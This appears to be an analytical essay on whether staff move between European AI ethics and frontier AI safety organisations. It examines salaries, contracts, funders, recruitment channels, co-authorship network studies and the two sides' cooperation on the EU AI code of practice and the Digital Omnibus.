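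If pay separates AI ethics organisations from frontier-risk ones, it probably does so more at senior levels. In 2026, The Future Society offered €53,900 for an analyst on its European team, €69,500 for an associate and €91,500 for a senior associate. The Institute for Law & AI advertised one-year posts for scholars of EU law at €90,000 to €155,000. The Berlin think tank interface offered a policy researcher in Brussels €49,200 to €52,800, so an analyst at The Future Society would earn only slightly more than a researcher at the top of that range.

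The AI Security Institute (AISI) can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, according to a May 2026 New York Times report republished by The Star. That is 55% more than CLTR's maximum for a policy manager. But a policy researcher moving from a charity is unlikely to earn close to that, because it is the top of AISI's scale and many of the institute's roughly 100 staff have technical skills that AI companies want.

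The same article reports that many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. People who make such sacrifices are unlikely to reject a job in the other tradition over a 14% difference in salary, though a junior researcher paying rent in London might.

Pay could discourage experienced people in another way. CLTR sets salaries according to skills and experience, and the range for this post is £28,335 wide. If CLTR gave little weight to eight years of work on public services, a candidate from the Ada Lovelace Institute might get an offer near the bottom of the range, and would lose more by this than a candidate with two years' experience.

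### Contracts

Two-year contracts could make moves easier or harder. They force people to look for work regularly, so a researcher whose contract is ending may consider employers they would otherwise ignore. But someone with a permanent job takes a risk by leaving it for a fixed-term one, and the risk is greater if former colleagues would hesitate to take them back.

The Ada Lovelace Institute used two-year contracts for its policy researcher, public services lead, Brussels head and qualitative researcher (*Qualitative Researcher*, 2025), but its associate director's post was permanent. AlgorithmWatch also starts people on two-year contracts but says it hopes to keep them for longer. CLTR's advert for AI policy managers doesn't specify a contract length, so it is unclear whether an Ada Lovelace Institute researcher would gain any security by moving there.

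The Ada Lovelace Institute would also consider a secondment for its public services post, in which someone works there temporarily and keeps their job elsewhere. This removes most of the risk for the employee, but it is a short engagement rather than a direct move.

### Do the same funders pay both sides?

The Nuffield Foundation still funds the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute says in *Our funders* that its partners and funders support its independence from government, universities and the private sector. American foundations have added smaller sums. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation awarded the institute $500,000 over two years. The Ford Foundation gave $250,000 for the two years to November 2026, which would cover about two junior salaries a year.

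The European AI & Society Fund supports many other organisations that work on present harms. Its latest programme offers €2 million for work with communities on data centres, jobs and the lives of young people.

Different donors support work on extreme risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that the fund recommended Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn make. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the fund recommended money for 89 organisations that year, about 86% of it for AI.

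The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its recommendations into tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. For one technical research network, the Main track recommended $43,000, the Freedom track $97,000 and the Fairness track nothing. So a single donor can use several sets of priorities. The Fairness track seems a natural place for a harms-focused organisation to apply, though its name doesn't show that any such organisation has received money from it.

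None of these grants connects the two sides. The nearest link is the Nuffield Foundation's funding of Jess Whittlestone's 2019 roadmap. But the grants are only part of the four organisations' income, and the two sides could easily share a funder. One possibility is Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy.

AI ethics and frontier-risk organisations have separate funders, which makes some experience less valuable after a move between them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted its associate director to have contacts in funding bodies, and called experience of managing relationships with key funders "highly desirable". A senior person from CLTR would know how to raise money but might not know the institute's funders. The difference in funders would hardly affect a junior researcher.

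SaferAI's Commission tender is an exception to this pattern of private donors. Public contracts pay for a defined piece of work, and any ethics or frontier-risk organisation with the expertise can bid. Such contracts could therefore give SaferAI a reason to hire from outside its usual circle, though this one required specialists in weapons risks.

### Who hears about the job?

Frontier-risk organisations get some of their recruits and publicity from effective altruism groups. Gabriella Overödder, who joined CLTR as operations manager when it announced Whittlestone's appointment, had been executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden. She had also done contract work for the Centre for Effective Altruism and for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

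SaferAI's research scientist job appeared on Effective Altruism New Zealand's website, and its standards researcher job appeared on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, advertised three jobs on the EA Forum in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*.

One copy of the Opportunities Board from about May 2026 lists nine vacancies. Some are at SaferAI, CeSIA and Apollo Research, but none are at the Ada Lovelace Institute or AlgorithmWatch. Nine vacancies are too few to prove that the board excludes harms-focused employers, which may have had no suitable posts that month.

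The board also lists jobs outside AI safety. Earlier in 2026 it advertised a post at interface, *Policy Researcher in AI Systems, Markets & Governance*, on the political economy of AI in Europe. Interface, formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, is the think tank where AlgorithmWatch's head of policy used to work, so a reader of the board could find an indirect route towards AI ethics.

The reverse is also possible, because frontier-risk organisations use general job sites, where people without contacts in effective altruism can find their vacancies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *People Operations Manager* (2025) appeared on CharityJob, which covers the whole British charity sector, and its *Strategic Communications Lead* appeared on the think-tank website Smart Thinking. EU Bubble Jobs, which serves Brussels, has listed posts at an AI governance organisation with its head office in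 Boston. The Ada Lovelace Institute has used the academic site jobs.ac.uk.

Personal recommendations can keep hiring within one tradition. CLTR offered £2,000 to anyone who referred the successful candidate for its AI policy post, payable once that person had passed probation. If nine out of ten people a referrer knows in AI policy work on extreme risks, and the referrer recommends people regardless of their tradition, about nine out of ten of those recommended will also work on extreme risks. The reward could bring in outsiders only if people with contacts on both sides heard about it.

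Fellowships can have a similar effect. The Talos fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, placed Alejandro Tlaie at SaferAI and Zoe Tzifa-Kratira at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. She turns technical AI safety research into policy recommendations there. The think tank also employs someone with human rights expertise, who works on climate interventions, and someone who studies AI and mental health in a separate project. Neither fellow went to a harms-focused employer, though two placements are weak evidence.

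The harms-focused side has its own meetings. In June 2025, 80 people from the European AI & Society Fund's funders and grantees met in Brussels, according to the Fund's *Cultivating our collective strength* (2025). Five grantees helped plan the programme, including the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology. The center's American organisation had worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute on a report about AI assurance, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

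People who attend meetings like this one learn who is good at what and who might soon need a job, even though it was not a recruitment event. In its 2023 advert, AlgorithmWatch wanted applicants to have a network in politics, academia and civil society. Someone from a frontier-risk organisation could easily have contacts in politics and academia but not in civil society.

### Distrust and conviction

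Nobody seems to have published a first-person account of moving between an AI ethics organisation and a frontier-risk one, or of refusing to. People who have moved might not want to criticise a former employer in such a small field. The public quarrel of 2023 shows that some researchers distrusted the other tradition, but it doesn't show that anyone turned down a job for that reason.

The closest available personal statements come from people who were already in CLTR's circle when they joined. Whittlestone saw "a real opportunity to shape policy related to extreme risks", and also praised the founders' commitment to a good working environment. Overödder said CLTR was filling a key gap. Sophie Dannreuther, a co-founder, said the two recruits' values were among the things CLTR needed. These statements are publicity, but they suggest that shared purpose matters to both employer and recruit.

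People in either field can have good reason to think their own work matters more, and so stay in it without disliking the other side. Someone who accepts the usual reasoning about extreme risks might think their work has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people. That would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than they would expect from a study of how councils buy software. A critic would reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, while the councils' mistakes are hurting people now.

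The word "security" may also put people off. Participants at the Brussels meeting discussed a "security first" narrative that governments use to justify facial recognition at borders and automated decisions about migrants. CLTR's advert lists national security and military risks among its focus areas, and AISI has the word in its name. Both organisations mostly use it to mean protection from dangerous uses of AI, but an applicant who has spent years opposing border surveillance might reasonably wonder what else the work would support.

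The participants also complained that people in power prefer technical or legal knowledge and don't treat the experience of marginalised communities as expertise. Frontier-risk organisations rely heavily on technical experts, so for someone who shares this complaint, joining one of these organisations could feel like accepting the hierarchy they had been trying to change.

The two sides can still cooperate despite these obstacles. SaferAI, for example, hosted a workshop in Brussels with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Moving jobs is harder than attending a workshop for a day or so, because it requires someone to publicly support the other side's priorities for years.

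### Are there simply too few vacancies?

These are small employers. CharityJob lists CLTR as having six to ten people, though that figure may be slightly out of date, and shows one vacancy with a closing date in June 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute's emerging technology team had six staff when it advertised for an associate director.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that CLTR and SaferAI each have one suitable policy vacancy every 18 months. A researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute would work for either, speaks French, and starts looking six months before a two-year contract ends. An average of about 0.67 suitable vacancies will appear in that time. If the researcher has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each job, the chance of a move is about 3%. It would take about 30 such researchers to produce one direct move on average, and the institute probably doesn't have that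 many.

Ministries, universities and companies advertise all year. A researcher who needs a salary by March will probably take one of those jobs, even if they would have preferred CLTR. People may also just like the work they know. Someone who enjoys interviewing social workers may not want to write about bioweapons, whatever they think about existential risk.

The shortage of vacancies would explain the lack of recruits from the other field in the published biographies, but not why people with so few jobs to choose from would rule out half of them. If many do, it is probably mainly because of their convictions, since the job adverts and pay give them little reason to.

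## Do separate career paths deepen the split between AI ethics and AI safety?

Convictions may keep people on one side. Some people bring them to their first job, and others may absorb them from colleagues. Separate career paths can deepen the split only if working on one side changes what people believe or whom they trust. That probably happens to some extent, but nobody seems to have measured it. The two largest studies of the divide compare research papers rather than careers. The only evidence on change over time suggests that the two fields' subjects are converging.

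### How separate routes could deepen the split

The argument has four steps:

1. Separate entry routes produce separate colleagues. Someone who enters through an AI safety fellowship meets other fellows, and someone who enters through a digital rights campaign meets campaigners.
2. Separate colleagues produce separate evidence and vocabulary. Newcomers learn which studies to cite, which methods to trust and what a word such as "safety" means.
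3. Separate evidence and vocabulary produce distrust. People dismiss kinds of evidence that they have never learned to produce.
4. Distrust keeps the routes apart. Employers don't advertise where the other side would look, candidates don't apply, and the next newcomers again meet only their own side.

The split would grow if distrust in turn pushed the two career paths further apart. Without that effect, each year's newcomers might learn to distrust the other side, but the paths would be no further apart for the next year's newcomers.

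The European evidence supports some steps in this argument better than others. Frontier-risk organisations have a clear talent pipeline, finding some of their staff through fellowships and effective altruism groups. But AlgorithmWatch's recruits came from newsrooms, ministries, parliaments and foundations, which are too varied to count as a common route. There is some evidence of different training and of distrust among prominent researchers, but nobody has documented a case in which distrust kept an organisation from opening a vacancy or a candidate from applying.

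### Do people choose employers who already agree with them?

The rival explanation is that people disagree first and then choose employers who share their views. This can produce exactly the same workforce, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose 100 people enter AI policy, and half of them think extreme risks deserve priority. Nine in ten choose an employer who shares their view, and nobody changes their mind. Frontier-risk organisations end up with 50 staff, of whom 45 put extreme risks first. Now suppose the same 100 people take jobs at random. Frontier-risk organisations start with 25 people who put extreme risks first and 25 who don't, but colleagues persuade 20 of the doubters, so 45 of the 50 staff again put extreme risks first.

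If a survey found that 90% of an organisation's staff shared a view on AI risk, it would not show whether they already held that view when they were hired or were persuaded by colleagues afterwards. Their career paths would have changed their views only if colleagues had persuaded them.

The history of the two fields partly supports the rival explanation. Bo and colleagues trace the early concerns of AI safety to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, and those of AI ethics to a longer tradition of research on the social effects of algorithms. Both fields had taken shape by the mid-2010s, before CLTR or SaferAI existed, so today's career paths cannot have caused the original disagreement, though they could have made it worse.

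The survey by Bo and colleagues offers some evidence against the idea that researchers sort themselves into research areas by their beliefs about risk. Respondents rated the seriousness of four scenarios, including biased decisions, the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Technical, governance and "sociotechnical" researchers (who study technology together with the people and institutions around it) largely agreed in their ratings. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area.

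However, these groups are disciplines, not the ethics and safety traditions. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two traditions together, so people who strongly dislike the other side probably don't attend.

One of their interviewees shows how both explanations can apply to the same person. This doctoral student wanted to study AI's effects on people, but the supervisor wanted higher benchmark scores. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the work that mattered and make the thesis look like conventional AI research. The supervisor controlled what kind of evidence the student produced, which fits the argument about career paths. But the student already held these convictions before the training and kept them throughout it.

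### Who writes papers with whom?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of the divide. It uses 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language technology in general, and three specialise in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI.

They first searched for 114 keywords typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". This left 11,831 papers. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also let in many that didn't belong. So they used a language model to classify whether each paper was mainly about either field, and this excluded almost half. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed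 with 109 and the other with 113.

Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and only 609 had both.

Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers. They kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these, 27% had published only on safety, 22% only on ethics and 51% on some mixture of the two. So about half of these authors had used both vocabularies, which is evidence against the idea that the two communities are completely separate.

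Their best-known result seems to contradict this. Among pairs of people who had written a paper together, 83.1% were in the same field. They take this as strong evidence of homophily, the tendency of people to work with others of their own group more often than they would by chance.

### How much would chance produce?

Some co-authorship ties would fall within one field even if nobody preferred their own. Suppose 60% of authors work on safety, 40% work on ethics, and they all choose co-authors at random. A tie would join two safety authors with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and two ethics authors with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. So 52% of ties would fall within one field by chance, and 83% would be 31 points above that.

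Half the authors are mixed, which complicates the real shares. If mixed authors form a third group, random pairing would put 38% of ties within a group (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²). But the published results imply only two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties are to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties are to other ethics authors. With two groups, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics for every tie between the fields. So 4.91 of every 5.91 ties are within a field, or 83.1%, which matches their figure for the whole network.

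Out of 100 ties, about 47 are within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two fields. Safety authors fill about 55% of the places in these ties, so random pairing would produce about 49 ties between the fields. The real network has only about a third as many.

The two-group calculation must have assigned authors with mixed records to one side or the other. A paper's keywords count towards the label of every co-author, so someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers cannot have co-written one. Every cross-field tie must therefore involve an author with a mixed record, and many of the same-field ties probably do too. Roytburg and Miller go too far when they describe the same-field ties as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field.

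Shared papers also push the result upwards. Suppose every author writes three papers, one of them with a particular colleague, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each author's label is the subject of most of their papers. If the joint paper is about safety, each co-author has a 75% chance of a safety label, since only one of their other two papers needs to be about safety. They get the same label with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, though nobody in the example prefers their own field.

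Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the ties at random. Both methods break the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so neither would reveal this problem.

The study's other network avoids this problem because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper only by its own keywords. In that network, 71.2% of ties joined papers from the same field, compared with about 50% expected by chance, since single-field papers divide almost equally between safety and ethics. This network measures how often the same people write in both fields, which is closer to a question about careers. The divide is real, but the "over 80%" figure probably exaggerates it.

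### What happens without the brokers?

A broker is a person or paper that connects two groups which otherwise have few links. To find brokers, Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were part of 58% of these chains, and the top 5% were part of 88.1%. (Their abstract attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but these results are about authors.)

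Most of this dependence on a few people has nothing to do with the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. When Roytburg and Miller gave the same network random safety and ethics labels, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains. In any network with a few very prolific authors, most short chains pass through them.

They then removed the best-connected authors in batches and measured the network again.

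| Authors removed | Ties within one field | Chains through the top 5% | The same, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |
| 400 | 90.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the links between the fields are extremely fragile, but their figures don't support their claim that these links decay much faster than in the random comparisons. After 200 removals, the share of chains through the top 5% had fallen by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 points with random labels and 59 points with randomly rewired ties. After 100 removals, the top 1% carried no chains in the real network or in either random version, presumably because all 46 people in that group had been removed.

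The rise in same-field ties is better evidence. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties that cross between fields falls from about 17% to 9%, so prolific authors evidently account for a disproportionate number of these ties. Some of them may run large laboratories and put their names on work by separate teams whose junior members might never meet.

The distances between authors also show a weaker split than the word "schism" suggests. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But such a chain connects only 15% of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to have a short connection to a random safety author than to another random ethics author. AI ethics appears here as a loose collection of groups,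 which fits the varied careers of AlgorithmWatch's staff.

In the proceedings version of their paper, Roytburg and Miller argue that the barriers, such as separate conferences, funding and university departments, are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the two fields share many themes. That may well be right, but their data don't cover funding, jobs or reasons for choosing a co-author, and the same network would appear if safety researchers weren't interested in ethics papers.

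### Do the two fields study different things?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the subjects of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organisations (including Anthropic, GovAI, CSER and AISI) and some individual researchers.

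Software first identified the words that distinguish the two sets. The two researchers then drew up lists of risks and remedies, and one of them assigned each paper to up to three categories after reading its title and abstract.

Ethics papers are mostly about discrimination, and only they cover topics such as algorithmic management at work and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Only safety papers cover outsiders who tamper with an AI agent's reward signals, and agents that collude or improve themselves. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, as the Ada Lovelace Institute does in its deliberations, while safety researchers almost never do. These differences support the claim that the two sides rely on separate evidence, but they don't show that having separate colleagues is the reason.

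The two fields also share concerns, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance, though sometimes for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of an AI system's decisions so that somebody can be held to account when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Two analysts could therefore agree that a model must be "explainable" without realising that they want different laws.

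Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety papers have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They measured this with software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. If separate career paths were steadily pushing the subjects apart, the papers should have become less alike by this measure.

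Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike, which would weaken this result. The choice of laboratories could also affect the trend. Convergence in subject matter is also poor evidence about distrust, because people can study the same subject while trusting each other less.

### Four ways to handle the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four modes of engagement between the traditions.

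| Mode | What people do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Positions harden, and newcomers meet hostility instead of clear arguments |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality or "technical work" | Caricatures of each side survive |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences and committees but keep separate agendas | Problems that belong to both sides get lost |
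| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work together on shared problems | Compromise can water down necessary criticism |

They think hostile exchanges alienate newcomers and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views, which is close to the last step of the argument about career paths. If they are right, the people most likely to move between the two kinds of organisation would be the first to leave the debate. This is plausible, but they did not interview any newcomers.

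The modes describe how researchers behave, not where they work. A researcher can practise critical bridging without changing employer, and one who has changed sides can become a harsh critic of the side they left. The published biographies show no direct moves between the two sides, which would be consistent with either peaceful coexistence or open hostility.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, particularly work on shared problems, and expect links between the communities to follow. The argument about career paths assumes the opposite order, in which people need shared colleagues before they can share evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't test their version either. They deliberately left links between the communities out of their study because examining them would need sociological or anthropological research they had not done. They also accept that funding and lobbying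 may be the main causes of confrontation.

### How do people enter AI safety?

The sociological paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this community forms: online forums and careers advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

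The argument begins with an imagined student who is interested in the ethics of technology. The student joins a university society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads papers from the same forums on how to make such models safer. The student's friends, careers advice and technical knowledge all come from one community.

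This is the best available account of how the way people enter a field could give them both colleagues and a shared idea of what counts as evidence. The student would presumably have gone into AI ethics if they had met a different society in the first week. But Ahmed and colleagues invented the student to illustrate a common path, so the example can't show how many people had firm views before they joined.

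*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned of a possible monoculture. Someone from AlgorithmWatch would enter such a network without a reputation that anyone could check, but so would someone from a bank. Most professions have jargon and networks, and without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

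A funder's 2023 survey gives some idea of how much these routes matter. It asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers service 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

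These are large shares, given that people could also answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". But a student who joins an AI safety group is probably worried about AI already. The group may have led the student into an AI safety career without changing their beliefs, and the student would still name it in the survey. The funder also had an interest in finding that its grants had worked.

There is a little evidence that entry routes change beliefs. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, raises the concern that some newcomers leave outreach events confused by the arguments but convinced of the conclusions. Such people have learned their view from the community rather than brought it with them, and they may struggle to discuss it with a sceptic from AI ethics. However, this is an insider's worry, and the post does not count how many people it applies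 to.

The AI safety community's distance from AI ethics may be part of a wider distance from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. One technical researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against traditional academic research. If so, they might treat a sociologist from the Ada Lovelace Institute the same way as a sociologist with no opinion on AI ethics.

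Experienced professionals from many fields find AI safety hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people, with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other professions, called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Someone from an AI ethics organisation who failed to get in could easily blame the split between ethics and safety for a difficulty that outsiders from other fields also face.

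### The missing study of AI ethics

Nobody seems to have studied recruitment into AI ethics in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in detail and did not examine AI ethics in depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that equivalent scholarly analysis of AI ethics is lacking.

AI safety looks like the more insular field partly because it is the one sociologists have studied. A similar study of AI ethics might find that its researchers also hear about jobs from friends, admire the same few books and learn early whom not to cite. Or it might find a less close-knit field with many ways in, as the co-authorship distances and AlgorithmWatch's biographies suggest.

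The closest available evidence is a survey and interviews by Bo and colleagues, which include people from both AI ethics and AI safety. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Several interviewees had supervisors or institutions that discouraged research with human participants. One theoretical researcher avoided such studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. This pressure would affect junior researchers most, since they depend on one supervisor for both approval and contacts.

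Another interviewee thought the two traditions used different methods but had the same "mental structure", and that it was hard to connect experts on AI's human side with people who wanted to learn from them. If this person is right, introducing people to each other would help more than arguing. But a researcher who volunteers for an interview about collaboration is probably more optimistic about it than most.

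### From conferences to think tanks

The two large studies cover researchers who publish papers, so their results may not apply to policy staff in London, Berlin or Paris. One problem is that Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a paper on how to regulate frontier AI could count as ethics or mixed, even though CLTR works on exactly this. Their safety keywords include "interpretability" and "AI robustness", which bring in engineers with no particular interest in extreme risks. A move from the Ada Lovelace Institute to CLTR might not be counted as a change of field.

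Their network also leaves out authors with only one paper, who make up 78% of those they found. That group presumably includes most newcomers, whose choices matter most to an argument about career paths. Policy staff are even rarer in the data, since they mostly write briefings and consultation responses rather than conference papers.

Co-authorship is also much easier than a change of job. A researcher can write with several people from both fields in a year while keeping the same job, but an employee of AlgorithmWatch has to leave that job to join SaferAI. Job moves between the fields are therefore likely to be rarer than co-authorship across them, even where relations are friendly.

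The obvious test is job homophily, the share of moves within the two fields that stay on the same side. It can't be calculated from the 33 biographies with a known earlier employer, because none of the 33 people came from another AI ethics or frontier-risk organisation. Most of them had probably spent years working with people from neither field before they joined one.

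## Would more exchange of staff help, or can the two cooperate without it?

The two kinds of organisation already cooperate without exchanging staff, mainly by signing the same letters and commenting on the same drafts. This works when both want the same change to a law or code, but less well for research that applies one side's methods to the other's subject, where exchanges would probably help most.

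Cooperation also depends on very few organisations. At least one of the Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch signed each of three open letters on EU AI rules in 2025 and 2026, but neither CLTR nor SaferAI signed any of them. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on the governance of advanced AI, signed two of the three.

### London, autumn 2023

The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on frontier AI. The organisers of the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and around the UK that week, wanted to widen the discussion. The Ada Lovelace Institute helped to edit the Fringe's report and compiled its civil society chapter. The Fringe's partners included Accenture, Mozilla and Google DeepMind, which builds frontier AI, but no non-profit that studies frontier risks.

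They could have agreed with much of the chapter. Its contributors doubted that voluntary codes would make companies put safety first, "now or in the longer term". They wanted an act of Parliament to let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce decisions. They also wanted AISI to study products in use, for example in hospitals, because many risks appear only in use. A separate panel of 11 members of the public recommended a global governing body for AI and something like a flight recorder for AI models, which investigators could open after a failure.

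The week before the summit, Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, held a closed meeting on what "safety" means to civil society. According to Hollis's *Connected Conversation*, only the participants received the notes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone from a frontier-risk organisation attended.

Harms-focused organisations got some of what they wanted from the summit. Connor Dunlop, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the European AI & Society Fund that the governments' joint declaration had recognised the harm AI was already causing in everyday life. He welcomed this but wanted enforceable law to follow.

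### The EU code of practice

Both sides worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports more than 1,400 participants, while Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000, including AI safety experts and civil society organisations.

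SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute had prepared for this together at their Brussels workshop. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, contributed to all three rounds and writes in his CV that the final draft included some recommendations word for word. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, sent comments for three of the working groups in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024).

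In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks that developers could choose to consider. Sixteen organisations and individuals objected in CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights charity 5Rights from the ethics side, and The Future Society and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that works on advanced AI, from the frontier-risk side.

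They answered three arguments for the change:

- The drafters wanted to build on safety frameworks that companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material.
- Some people thought that these risks arise when a company turns a model into a product. The signatories replied that the AI Act also makes the model's developer responsible, and that choices in training affect the risks.
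- Others thought that a "systemic" risk had to come from a model's unusually powerful abilities. The signatories replied that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact.

SaferAI's raters also criticised company frameworks, but for their poor handling of catastrophic risks. Both criticisms imply that existing company practice was a weak basis for the code, although each side would have added different things to it.

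The Ada Lovelace Institute published its own response to the draft. In it, Gaia Marcus regretted that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and apparently weakened protection for whistleblowers. But she welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to avoid independent assessment, and called the draft significant progress overall. To show that the burden was small, she cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the rules on systemic risk would cover only about 25 models. A frontier-risk organisation could have made nearly all of these points.

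The European Commission published the final code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, calls it a significant step towards including fundamental rights in the governance of these models. The Commission has since hired outside evaluators. Segerie lists a contract for 2026 to 2028, in a consortium with three technical organisations, to work on risks of harmful manipulation. Harms-focused organisations also study manipulation, but none is in the consortium.

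### The Digital Omnibus

The two sides cooperated much less on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that delayed and weakened parts of the AI Act. In July 2025, before the Commission had published a proposal, 43 organisations and nine individuals signed the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. AlgorithmWatch and The Future Society signed, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, SaferAI and CLTR did not.

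The Commission went ahead in November. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of the consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". In April 2026, 41 signatories asked lawmakers to reject it, according to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026). AlgorithmWatch was one of them. The list of names in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* includes no frontier-risk organisation, and this time The Future Society was missing too.

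The letter's subject probably explains this better than hostility does. It deals with biometric identification, AI in schools and medical devices. Under the AI Act, a company that decides its system isn't high-risk must still record it in a public database. The Commission had proposed to delete this duty, and the letter defends it. The duty would matter a great deal to AlgorithmWatch, which needs to know which systems exist before it can audit them, and much less to people who study a few dozen frontier models.

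The rights groups had to fight the Omnibus without the frontier-risk organisations, though there is no sign that those organisations supported it. In June, AlgorithmWatch contributed to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which condemns the text that negotiators agreed on 7 May. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

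### A UK bill and the incidents of 2026

In Britain the two sides have had no bill to support or oppose together. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants legislation and CLTR works on the regulation of frontier AI, so they would have reason to cooperate. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and the two organisations don't seem to have campaigned jointly for one. Agreeing on amendments to a draft is much easier than agreeing on what a law should contain.

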